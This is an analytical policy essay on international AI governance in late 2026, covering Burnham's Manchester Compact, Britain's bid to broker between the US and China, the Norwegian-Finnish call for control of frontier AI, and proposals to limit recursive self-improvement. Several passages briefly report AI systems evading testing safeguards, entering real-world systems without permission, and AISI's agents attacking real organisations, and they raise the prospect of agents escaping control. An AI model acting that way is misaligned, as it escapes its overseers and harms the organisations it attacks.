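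Others doubted that Burnham could deliver. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought his timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board.

Burnham said some people at the leading companies already thought intervention was needed. The heads of rival companies called for restraint in September, but Martin warned at the time, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. That risk is a reason to put any limit into law.

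The most serious complaint against the compact is that it sets no limit on self-improving AI, which campaigners had demanded before the compact existed. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called in September for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. On 18 November the institute published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Burnham repeats the worry in his release but sets no limit.

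The principle that humans always retain control is not enough to set the limit. Burnham's defenders could say that it implies one, because research without people would break the principle, but the imaginary company keeps people in the process and still loses most of the control. Burnham would presumably answer that he is starting a conversation, and that a hard limit in the opening draft might drive Washington away. That is a reasonable argument for a first draft, but a much weaker one for the text that leaders sign.

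A limit on recursive self-improvement also needs to define the term. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to distinguish it from ordinary AI development and how to decide which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A careless definition could cover any company that uses AI to write code, as most now do.

Some critics think the idea of recursive self-improvement is overblown. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it speculative and notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public. If he is right, a well-drawn limit would burden companies very little, because none would ever reach it.

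Governments could base the limit on companies' existing safety policies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and such policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, including automated AI research. The compact could require a company that crosses its own threshold to tell governments and wait to hand more research to AI until independent evaluators have checked its controls. Companies might respond by raising their thresholds, so governments would eventually need a common one. Anthropic told investors that it may soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, so the rule could become relevant before the leaders arrive in Manchester.

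## Britain as honest broker between the United States and China

A guardrail will apply to most frontier developers only if the United States and China accept it. Burnham's fifth premise was that Britain is well suited to bring the two together. The day before his speech, he told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" and could be an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc.

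### What a broker needs

An honest broker is a third party who helps rivals reach a deal without trying to gain from its terms. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck made the phrase famous in 1878, when he offered to mediate a dispute over the Balkans between Russia and its rivals. They reached an agreement, but the Russians felt cheated by Germany, which they had considered a friend.

A broker usually needs the trust of both sides, no large stake in the outcome, and something to offer, such as money, protection, information or a quiet place to talk. Few brokers have all three. When Norway hosted secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993, both sides trusted it, but it could offer little beyond discretion and hospitality. In 1978, the United States was closer to Israel than to Egypt, yet it brokered the Camp David accords between them, partly by promising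 both substantial aid.

Leaning towards one side can even help a mediator. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a government will believe a mediator who urges restraint only if it thinks the mediator is on its side. Otherwise it will suspect that the mediator would say the same to anyone to avoid a fight. By that logic, American officials might accept a warning from London that they would ignore from a neutral country, but Chinese officials would have no such reason to listen to Britain.

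### How Burnham's grounds measure up

Burnham gave the General Assembly a list of Britain's diplomatic ties, and he had told reporters that AISI's expertise would help too.

| Ground | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Closest ally of the United States | American officials take British calls and share intelligence | Gives China a reason to doubt Britain's neutrality |
| Ties with the EU | Britain could help fit a G20 text to European law | Britain left the EU and cannot speak for it |
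| Work with China | The two leaders are talking | They disagree about Hong Kong, Ukraine and hacking |
| Work with India and Brazil | Both must agree to any G20 text | Neither can deliver the United States or China |
| Security Council seat | Britain chaired the council's first debate on AI, in 2023 | The United States and China have permanent seats too |
| Commonwealth | Reaches dozens of countries outside the G20 | Neither the United States nor China belongs |
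| CPTPP | China has applied to join, and members decide by consensus | The pact deals with trade, and the United States is not a member |
| AISI | Can supply tests, evidence and trained staff | Its early access depends on American companies and the White House |

Most of these connections help Britain more with other countries than with the United States and China, the two Burnham most needs. The CPTPP is a partial exception because China wants to join and Britain, as a member, has a say in whether it can. But the other members would be very unlikely to let Burnham trade access to their markets for a promise about AI, and the United States would object loudly.

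AISI is Britain's strongest qualification for the role of broker. It has tested models from both countries, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, and can offer technical help that most governments can't. But it tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, so Chinese officials may see it as part of the American side.

Britain has a stake in the outcome. It wants early access to American models, investment from the companies that build them, and protection against hackers, some of whom it links to China. It looks more neutral than the United States or China only because it has no leading British-owned frontier developer to protect.

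Burnham cited good relations with the United States and Europe but only "a strong dialogue" with China, according to ABC News. That more modest claim about China seems fair. He and President Xi Jinping had spoken by phone at Burnham's request on 8 September, two weeks before the speech. Xi said the two countries had more common interests than differences and named technology as an area where they could work together. Burnham raised Hong Kong, human rights and Russia's war in Ukraine, according to *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026).

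### Trump's position, from "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump changed his tone several times that autumn:

- **14 September:** He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- **22 September:** Hours before Burnham spoke, he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he renamed "super intelligence". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added, according to Hits Radio.
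- **25 September:** After he met Xi in Washington, the White House announced a US-Chinese dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with serious incidents.
- **4 October:** He announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.
- **Early November:** "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.
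- **19 November:** At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

By November Trump was willing to discuss dangers he had dismissed in September. His position on international control had not changed, and he still judged every safeguard by whether it would help China catch up.

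Burnham has a little room to negotiate. If each country applied the compact through its own laws, no outside body would control American AI, so the compact could not fairly be called a "globalist scheme of control." Trump's Shenzhen remark is a bigger obstacle because it rules out robust regulation of any kind, including American law. Trump might accept a short list of shared duties if he could call them guardrails and say that China had accepted them too.

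Personal relations may help slightly. Burnham told reporters that he and Trump had "found a connection" in two phone calls, and Trump had called him "a nice guy", though "unfortunately" a liberal. But there is no public evidence that Burnham promoted his plan at their first meeting, in New York on 22 September. Downing Street had said AI would dominate his diplomacy there, and he had taken his AI minister with him, but the Prime Minister's Office account of the meeting does not mention AI.

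According to the account, Burnham repeated his call for the release of Jimmy Lai, a British publisher imprisoned in Hong Kong. He had good reason to raise the case, but doing so put Britain on the American side of a dispute with China in the same week that he offered to act as a broker between the two countries.

### Could the new Congress matter?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, ten months before the Manchester summit. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

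Congress has no formal role in a G20 declaration. Trump could sign one without asking the Senate, and a later president could drop it just as easily. Congress can pass a bill over Trump's veto, but that takes two-thirds of each house and so would need many Republican votes.

Congress could still help Burnham indirectly. If it made AI companies report serious incidents to the federal government, a G20 duty to do the same would require almost nothing new of the United States, and Trump's negotiators would have less reason to resist it. Congress could also put more money into the American testing centre. Its hearings might uncover evidence about the companies that British MPs cannot compel them to hand over. None of this is quick, and Burnham would be unwise to plan his presidency around it.

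### What China has asked for

China has had its own plan since 2023, when Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, presented a more detailed action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Li argued for new global institutions at the General Assembly that September, as Edwards (2025) reported in *Li Qiang at the U.N.*

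On 16 July 2026, four days before Burnham took office, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organisation with its headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The article is an opinion piece that favours the American alternative. China's foreign ministry describes the organisation as a way to make AI more accessible to poorer countries and help them develop it for their own needs. At a training workshop in September, a Chinese assistant foreign minister warned against letting a few countries and companies "monopolize AI resources", according to the Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

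Chinese officials also talk about safety in terms close to Burnham's. On 14 September regulators published the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends countermeasures. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He added that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

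Burnham faces a problem of status as well as venue. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Chinese leaders want an equal role in setting international AI standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links that ambition to the growing strength of Chinese models. Chinese negotiators are therefore unlikely to accept a text that Britain and the United States have settled between themselves, even if its contents are sensible.

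China does not appear to have responded publicly to Burnham's proposal. The closest it came was on 4 November, after the NCSC said China was "highly likely" to use AI routinely for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, called the claim a pretext for holding back Chinese AI and said it "hurts the UK's credibility" in cooperation on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026).

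Outsiders can learn little about the hacking from the denial, since any government would be expected to deny such a charge. But the denial shows how easily being a possible target of Chinese hackers can interfere with Britain's role as a broker. Burnham could hardly tell the NCSC to keep quiet, since British companies need its warnings. He could ask officials to brief Chinese diplomats before such reports come out, and keep the AI talks going through the disputes that follow.

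### The EU and India

The EU already has binding rules for frontier developers, and officials to enforce them. Its main risk in Manchester is a weak text that others could cite against those rules. Governments use G20 language as a reference point at home, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. European negotiators will probably insist that any standard be a minimum.

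India has taken a lighter approach. Its government published guidelines in November 2025 that favoured existing laws over a new AI statute, and the summit it hosted three months later emphasised sharing the benefits of AI. India has little reason to oppose incident reporting by American and Chinese companies, but it would have more reason to resist limits on open models, which its own companies can download and adapt without paying a foreign developer for every use. Burnham is most likely to need India's help on his fourth guardrail, keeping AI away from bad actors, but that is also where India's support is least certain.

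### Britain's dependence on the United States

Chinese officials can point out that the United States could punish Britain by cutting off AISI's early access to new models. The White House had already interrupted that access in September, and Burnham would risk it again if he backed a Chinese amendment that Trump disliked. The new AI defence partnership gives Chinese officials another reason for suspicion.

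Burnham can reply that dependence on the United States is also why Americans might listen to him. Britain has more to lose than a neutral country if American AI companies decide that cooperation isn't worthwhile, so its advice is unlikely to be a trick to slow them down. This is Kydd's argument again, but it works only in Washington. To persuade Chinese officials, Burnham probably needs a partner they trust more. Singapore would be a good candidate. It brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and although it is not a G20 member, hosts often invite it as a guest.

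Darren Jones suggested a smaller role that suits Britain better. He wanted the government to join the Norwegian-Finnish call and offer to broker agreement with the United States on how to apply it. Britain would then mediate between the United States and other democracies, most of which already trust Britain. This would not bring in China, but Britain's closeness to Washington would mostly be an advantage.

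Britain also has no frontier AI company, so Burnham cannot promise to slow down a British rival to OpenAI or DeepSeek in exchange for similar promises from them. The young British companies that Cavanaugh and Singer see as bargaining chips will not be important enough by November 2027 to change American or Chinese policy. For now Britain can offer expertise, a meeting place and a draft.

### Two countries afraid of falling behind

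Even a neutral broker would face each country's fear that the other will use a slowdown to get ahead. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country.

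How much a broker can do about this depends on what each government wants most. Suppose each must choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Give each outcome a score for how much a government likes it:

| Outcome for one government | If it most wants safety | If it most wants to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It races while the other slows down | 2 | 4 |
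| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down while the other races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side slows down. Slowing down is then worth 3*p* on average to either kind of government. For a government that most wants safety, racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so it should slow down whenever *p* is above one half. A broker who raised that government's estimate of *p* from 40 to 60 percent would change its decision. For a government that most wants to lead, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 3*p*, so no amount of reassurance would make it slow down.

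Bessent's remarks suggest that the United States is in the second position on the overall power of its models, but both governments may be in the first position on narrower dangers. Neither gains much from releasing a model that helps terrorists before the other does, or from losing control of its own agents. Brokering is much more promising on these dangers, provided each side can see enough of what the other is doing to trust it.

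Burnham acknowledged in November that it would not be easy to establish a regime both countries accept, according to Sputnik's summary of his comments to *The Economist*. Divisions in his own government may also make this harder. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, lists them among the obstacles.

### Do they need a broker at all?

Trump and Xi have been making progress without Burnham. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said after their September meeting that the new AI dialogue would meet by November. A few days after the White House statement, China said it was willing to keep talking, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

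The two presidents went further in Shenzhen, where Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported that Trump and Xi agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety, though Trump said they had not discussed what superintelligence meant. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, around the time Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

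Direct contact between the United States and China is the most encouraging development for AI safety in this account, but it weakens Burnham's case for Britain as a go-between. The two governments have little need of one if they can talk directly, and they may not want to share the credit.

But direct talks could easily break down. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the truce. Thorbecke argues for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, yet Trump and Xi discuss AI at the same meetings as tariffs and farm exports. A G20 working group of technical officials could keep meeting if the presidents stopped speaking. It would also give other countries a say, which matters because an AI agent that escapes from an American or Chinese company could do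 damage anywhere.

Britain may therefore be more useful for working out details than for getting the two sides to talk. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would tell the other. AISI has had to think about both questions since its own agents attacked real organisations in July.

### What all sides might accept

Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. They do not yet agree on which AI risks are most serious, so he thinks a full treaty is too ambitious. But he warns that if they focus only on what they can agree on today, their rules could become obsolete as the technology changes.

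Incident reporting fits that advice fairly well. Each government would collect reports from its own companies and warn the others when an incident might spread. The warning could cover what the system did, whom it affected and how people stopped it, without revealing how the model works. The United States would avoid foreign inspectors, China would have the same duties as everyone else, the EU could keep its stricter deadlines, and India would get warnings it cannot produce itself. Governments could add new types of incident without renegotiating the whole agreement.

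Shared testing methods should also be possible, because the G20's ministers, including those from the United States and China, have already encouraged better ways to measure AI. China is not a founding member of the network of national AI institutes, so Britain could invite Chinese researchers to a joint exercise on an open model such as Kimi K3. Anyone can download the model, so no company would have to reveal secrets. The researchers could compare their results and find out why they differed, which would be useful even if the politicians agreed on nothing else.

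Human control is the easiest principle for governments to sign. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi has said AI must develop under human control. Trump has accepted a version of the principle for military decisions. The risk is that every government signs it and does nothing more. Burnham would get more from it if he attached one practical duty, such as requiring companies to test regularly whether they can stop their own AI agents.

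He could deal with China's preference for the UN by presenting the finished text to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries outside the G20 could comment on it or adopt it. Trump would dislike a UN role, but presenting the text there would give the UN no power over American companies.

Foreign inspection of unreleased models, a common limit on how capable AI may become, and a new international regulator all look unachievable by November 2027. The United States would reject all three under its present policy, and China would probably refuse inspections that it saw as spying. If Burnham insists on any of the three, he will probably have to settle for an agreement among a smaller group of willing countries.

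## Agreement among willing countries: the Norwegian-Finnish call

A smaller group had already formed when Burnham spoke. On 21 September, the day before his speech, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release in Finnish, Stubb said that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

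### What the signatories want

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is under 300 words long. It begins with the benefits of AI, then notes that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, which is a fair description of July's incidents at OpenAI and AISI. The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and make three requests:

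- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

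Press reports described this as a call for mandatory testing before release, but the leaders address the request to companies, and a company can make a test mandatory only for itself. The leaders do not ask governments to require the tests by law. They may well have meant to, but a developer that follows its own safety policy could argue that it already does what they want.

"Explore" doesn't commit anyone to much either, and the text contains no thresholds or deadlines. Støre went further in the press release, saying that frontier AI should advance only at a pace that lets people keep control of it, but the text he and the others signed contains no request about pace.

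### Who signed

The list at the launch has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

Five of the countries belong to the G20: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The others are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. As Stanciuc points out, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are missing.

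The group therefore includes hardly any of the companies that build frontier models. Some members would like to change that, though they are a long way from having a competitor to OpenAI. In March, Canada and Norway agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

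### What has followed

The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call. The call also came up at a UN special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Her judgement is not fully neutral, because her government helped write the call. Her ministry described the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, which is vaguer than what the leaders asked for in September.

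The list remained open to other leaders, but Britain does not appear to have joined by 5 December. It signed a separate agreement with Norway on 12 November. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments say they will explore closer work on testing between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, and closer work between the two countries' military AI offices. They also want to find ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives" to reinforce cooperation in international forums. The plural "initiatives" suggests they still regard Burnham's plan and Støre's as separate projects. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the call by name.

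Britain has moved closer to the call in substance. On 30 November, Burnham's central principle, as the Prime Minister's Office put it, was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which is nearly the same as the leaders' line about human control. His compact also includes incident reporting and independent verification. Its main omissions are testing before release and a possible international institution.

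### Should Britain have signed?

Critics were urging the government to back the call on the afternoon of 22 September, hours before Burnham spoke (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). According to Hits Radio, Darren Jones, who wanted Britain to sign and then broker terms with Washington, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies".

Burnham answered that his G20 plan would bring together other countries' initiatives, including Norway's. This is a reasonable position for a future host. If Britain had signed, American and Chinese negotiators could have suspected that Burnham's G20 draft was the Norwegian-Finnish text under another name. The Trump administration had also opposed new AI institutions three weeks earlier, so signing would have put Britain at odds with Washington on this issue before its presidency began.

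But signing would hardly have ruled Britain out as a negotiator. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye all backed the American-led G20 principles in early September and signed the call later that month. The call is also loose enough that Burnham could have endorsed it without promising to support any particular institution.

It was the second time in nineteen months that Britain had not signed an AI text that Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands had signed. At the Paris summit in 2025, Starmer's government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance. That complaint applies less well to the call, which contains some suggestions on the subject.

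#### Was access to American models the reason?

According to Hits Radio, Jones said the government wanted to stay close to Washington partly because of AISI's special access to American models. Protecting that access could have been another motive for staying out, if the government thought that signing might annoy the White House.

There is decent circumstantial evidence for this. British officials had good reason to be nervous, because the Trump administration had already cut off foreign access to Fable, and AISI lost its early access to some new American models in September.

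Australia and Canada both signed, although they are close American allies. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it might seem, because neither had as much early access to lose. AISI got its access back on 12 October, which fits the theory but also fits the government's explanation that Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for it.

No minister appears to have given access as the reason for not signing. Jones was describing British policy towards the United States in general, and he added that he saw no reason why Britain couldn't sign. Access is therefore a plausible but unproven motive, and Burnham's wish to keep his options open for the G20 would explain the decision about as well. He may have had both reasons, or he may have preferred to lead his own initiative.

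### A treaty to pause superintelligence

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, proposed a much more drastic plan in his party conference speech on the day Burnham spoke at the UN. He called for a global treaty to "press pause" on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and for a new international safety agency.

A pause would deal directly with the danger that the Manchester Compact leaves out, but a treaty imposing one would be very hard to write. Nobody knows exactly which training run would produce a superintelligent system, so the treaty would have to stop companies at an earlier point that inspectors could measure, such as the amount of computing power or the share of research that AI does unaided. Davey's agency would presumably do the inspecting.

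The treaty would also need the United States and China more than any other proposal does. If Norway, Kenya and Singapore agreed to pause work on superintelligence, almost nothing would change, because none of them is close to building it. Davey leads an opposition party, so he cannot negotiate a treaty himself, but he can press Burnham by showing that some voters want more than guardrails.

### The Future of Life Institute's response

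Three days after the call's launch, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' interest in pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). His colleague Mark Brakel replied more fully to the call on 28 September.

Brakel called the proposed institution an excellent first step but wanted "independent, binding oversight". He said governments should press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Unlike Davey's treaty, this pressure could start without a long negotiation, because any government with influence over a company could apply it now.

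Deciding when the limits should begin and end is difficult. By AISI's definition, recursive self-improvement hasn't started, so companies could accept a limit on it without changing anything. A useful limit would have to cover research that AI mostly does while people supervise. Since AISI knows of no method that reliably makes a model do what its developers want, limits that last "until the research to make it safe has been done" could last a very long time. Brakel might say that this is why the limits are necessary, but companies and governments would want to know what evidence would be enough to lift them.

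He had two other demands. The first was that governments must not give AI companies a liability shield, a law protecting them from being sued over harm their systems cause. Companies sometimes ask for such protection in return for accepting regulation. The second was more investment in hardware verification, which uses features of computer chips, or devices attached to them, to check what the chips are doing. Ideally, an inspector could confirm, without seeing any company secrets, that a data centre was not training a forbidden model. The technology is still largely experimental, but it could make a deal between the United States and China much easier to check.

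| Proposal | Main demand | New international body | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Four guardrails, starting with human control | None announced | All G20 members |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Testing before release, common standards and shared incident reports | One to explore | Any willing government |
| Davey's treaty | A pause on superintelligent AI | A safety agency | The United States and China above all |
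| Future of Life Institute | Immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, with binding oversight | Welcomes the idea, but wants more | Governments that can put pressure on developers |

### A few willing countries or everyone

A group of willing countries doesn't have to wait for the most reluctant government. Its members could adopt a strict testing rule next year, find out what works and let others join later. The G20's advantage is that it includes every country with a leading frontier developer, but any of those countries can hold out for weaker wording.

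Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics think tank LSE IDEAS, describe two risks relevant to this choice. "Fragmentation risk" is the danger that competing regimes led by the G7 and China will split AI standards. "Hollowness risk" is the danger that new mechanisms will have little substance. A willing group is more likely to cause fragmentation, particularly as China has already set up its own AI organisation, while a G20 agreement is more likely to be hollow.

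A small group can also produce a text that commits it to little, because leaving out objectors helps only if the remaining governments want the same specific thing. The governments that signed the Norwegian-Finnish call were free to leave out anyone who disagreed, and they still settled for "explore". Similarly, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable AI risk, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Britain and the United States were among them. More than two years later, Støre and Stubb's group was still referring to thresholds without naming any.

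The ban on anti-personnel landmines is probably the best precedent for going ahead without the big powers. In 1996, UN negotiations that required consensus produced only weak limits. Canada then invited willing countries to write a ban, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but mines became much less acceptable, and even the United States used almost none in the following decades.

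That success has since been partly reversed. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the AI call, have left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined. Their departure suggests that an AI agreement could also lose members if it asks them to give up something useful while a threatening rival keeps it. Incident reporting and testing before release carry less of this risk, because a country loses little by requiring them even if its rivals don't.

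### How a small group's rules can bind outsiders

Companies can end up following an agreement's rules even if their own country never signs it, usually because they want access to the markets of countries that did. If a group of rich countries requires independent testing before a model can be sold there, an American company has to arrange the tests or lose those customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's version of this the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when following one strict rule everywhere is cheaper for a company than making a different product for each market.

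Testing suits this approach well because a developer that has tested a model for Germany has also tested it for Japan and Texas. People outside the group therefore benefit even if their governments do nothing.

The threat of losing market access could support the testing in the Norwegian-Finnish call much better than it could support Davey's pause. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and earns $5 billion a year in profit from the group's countries. It would gladly pay $50 million for outside testing to keep that profit. But if the group told it to stop building more capable models anywhere in the world, complying could put all $50 billion of its revenue at risk, so it would probably leave the group's markets instead.

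Eight of the signatories are EU countries, which already have binding rules under the AI Act. The call would add most if Canada, Australia and Singapore passed similar laws, since a developer would then lose far more by leaving the group's markets. But even a large group could not use market access to control a model that a company uses only internally in California. It also could not easily keep out a Chinese open model that anyone can download.

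The group also has influence through hardware, because the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines and the United Arab Emirates is paying for data centres. The two countries could in principle supply machines or computing power only to companies that accept independent testing. But ASML's machines contain American parts and the Emirates need American chips, so Washington could stop either country from doing so.

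Trump could also retaliate against countries over ordinary market rules. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American technology companies. A group that includes Germany and Canada can resist this better than Britain could alone, but the threat makes every member less certain to keep its promise.

### A British coalition of the willing

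On 4 December, the Greek news site Enikos summarised a Politico analysis of Burnham's plan under the headline "Coalition of the Willing" for AI. Starmer and Emmanuel Macron had used the phrase in 2025 for countries prepared to help protect Ukraine. Enikos said Burnham hoped to unite rich countries around common AI standards, as Gordon Brown did on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

It is unclear whether the phrase came from Burnham, Politico or the Greek editors, so it can't be taken as government policy. According to the same summary, Britain will first seek G20 consensus on technical standards, so a coalition looks more like a fallback than a replacement for the G20 plan.

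An agreement among willing countries could be a good fallback. Britain, the EU and the five G20 countries that signed the call make up a third of the G20's 21 members. Together they could prepare a detailed agreement on testing and incident reporting during 2027, offer it to the whole G20, and adopt it themselves if the others refused. That would also give Burnham some leverage, because American negotiators might rather help write rules that American companies would have to follow anyway than leave the drafting to Europeans.

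Washington might treat the coalition as hostile and stop cooperating, especially if Britain forms it too openly or too early. Britain's main contribution to any coalition would be AISI's experience with unreleased models, and AISI depends on American companies and the White House for access to them. If Washington cut off that access, Britain would have much less to offer its partners. Burnham could reduce this risk by asking the coalition to start with incident reporting, which California already requires of the same companies and which needs no access to unreleased models.
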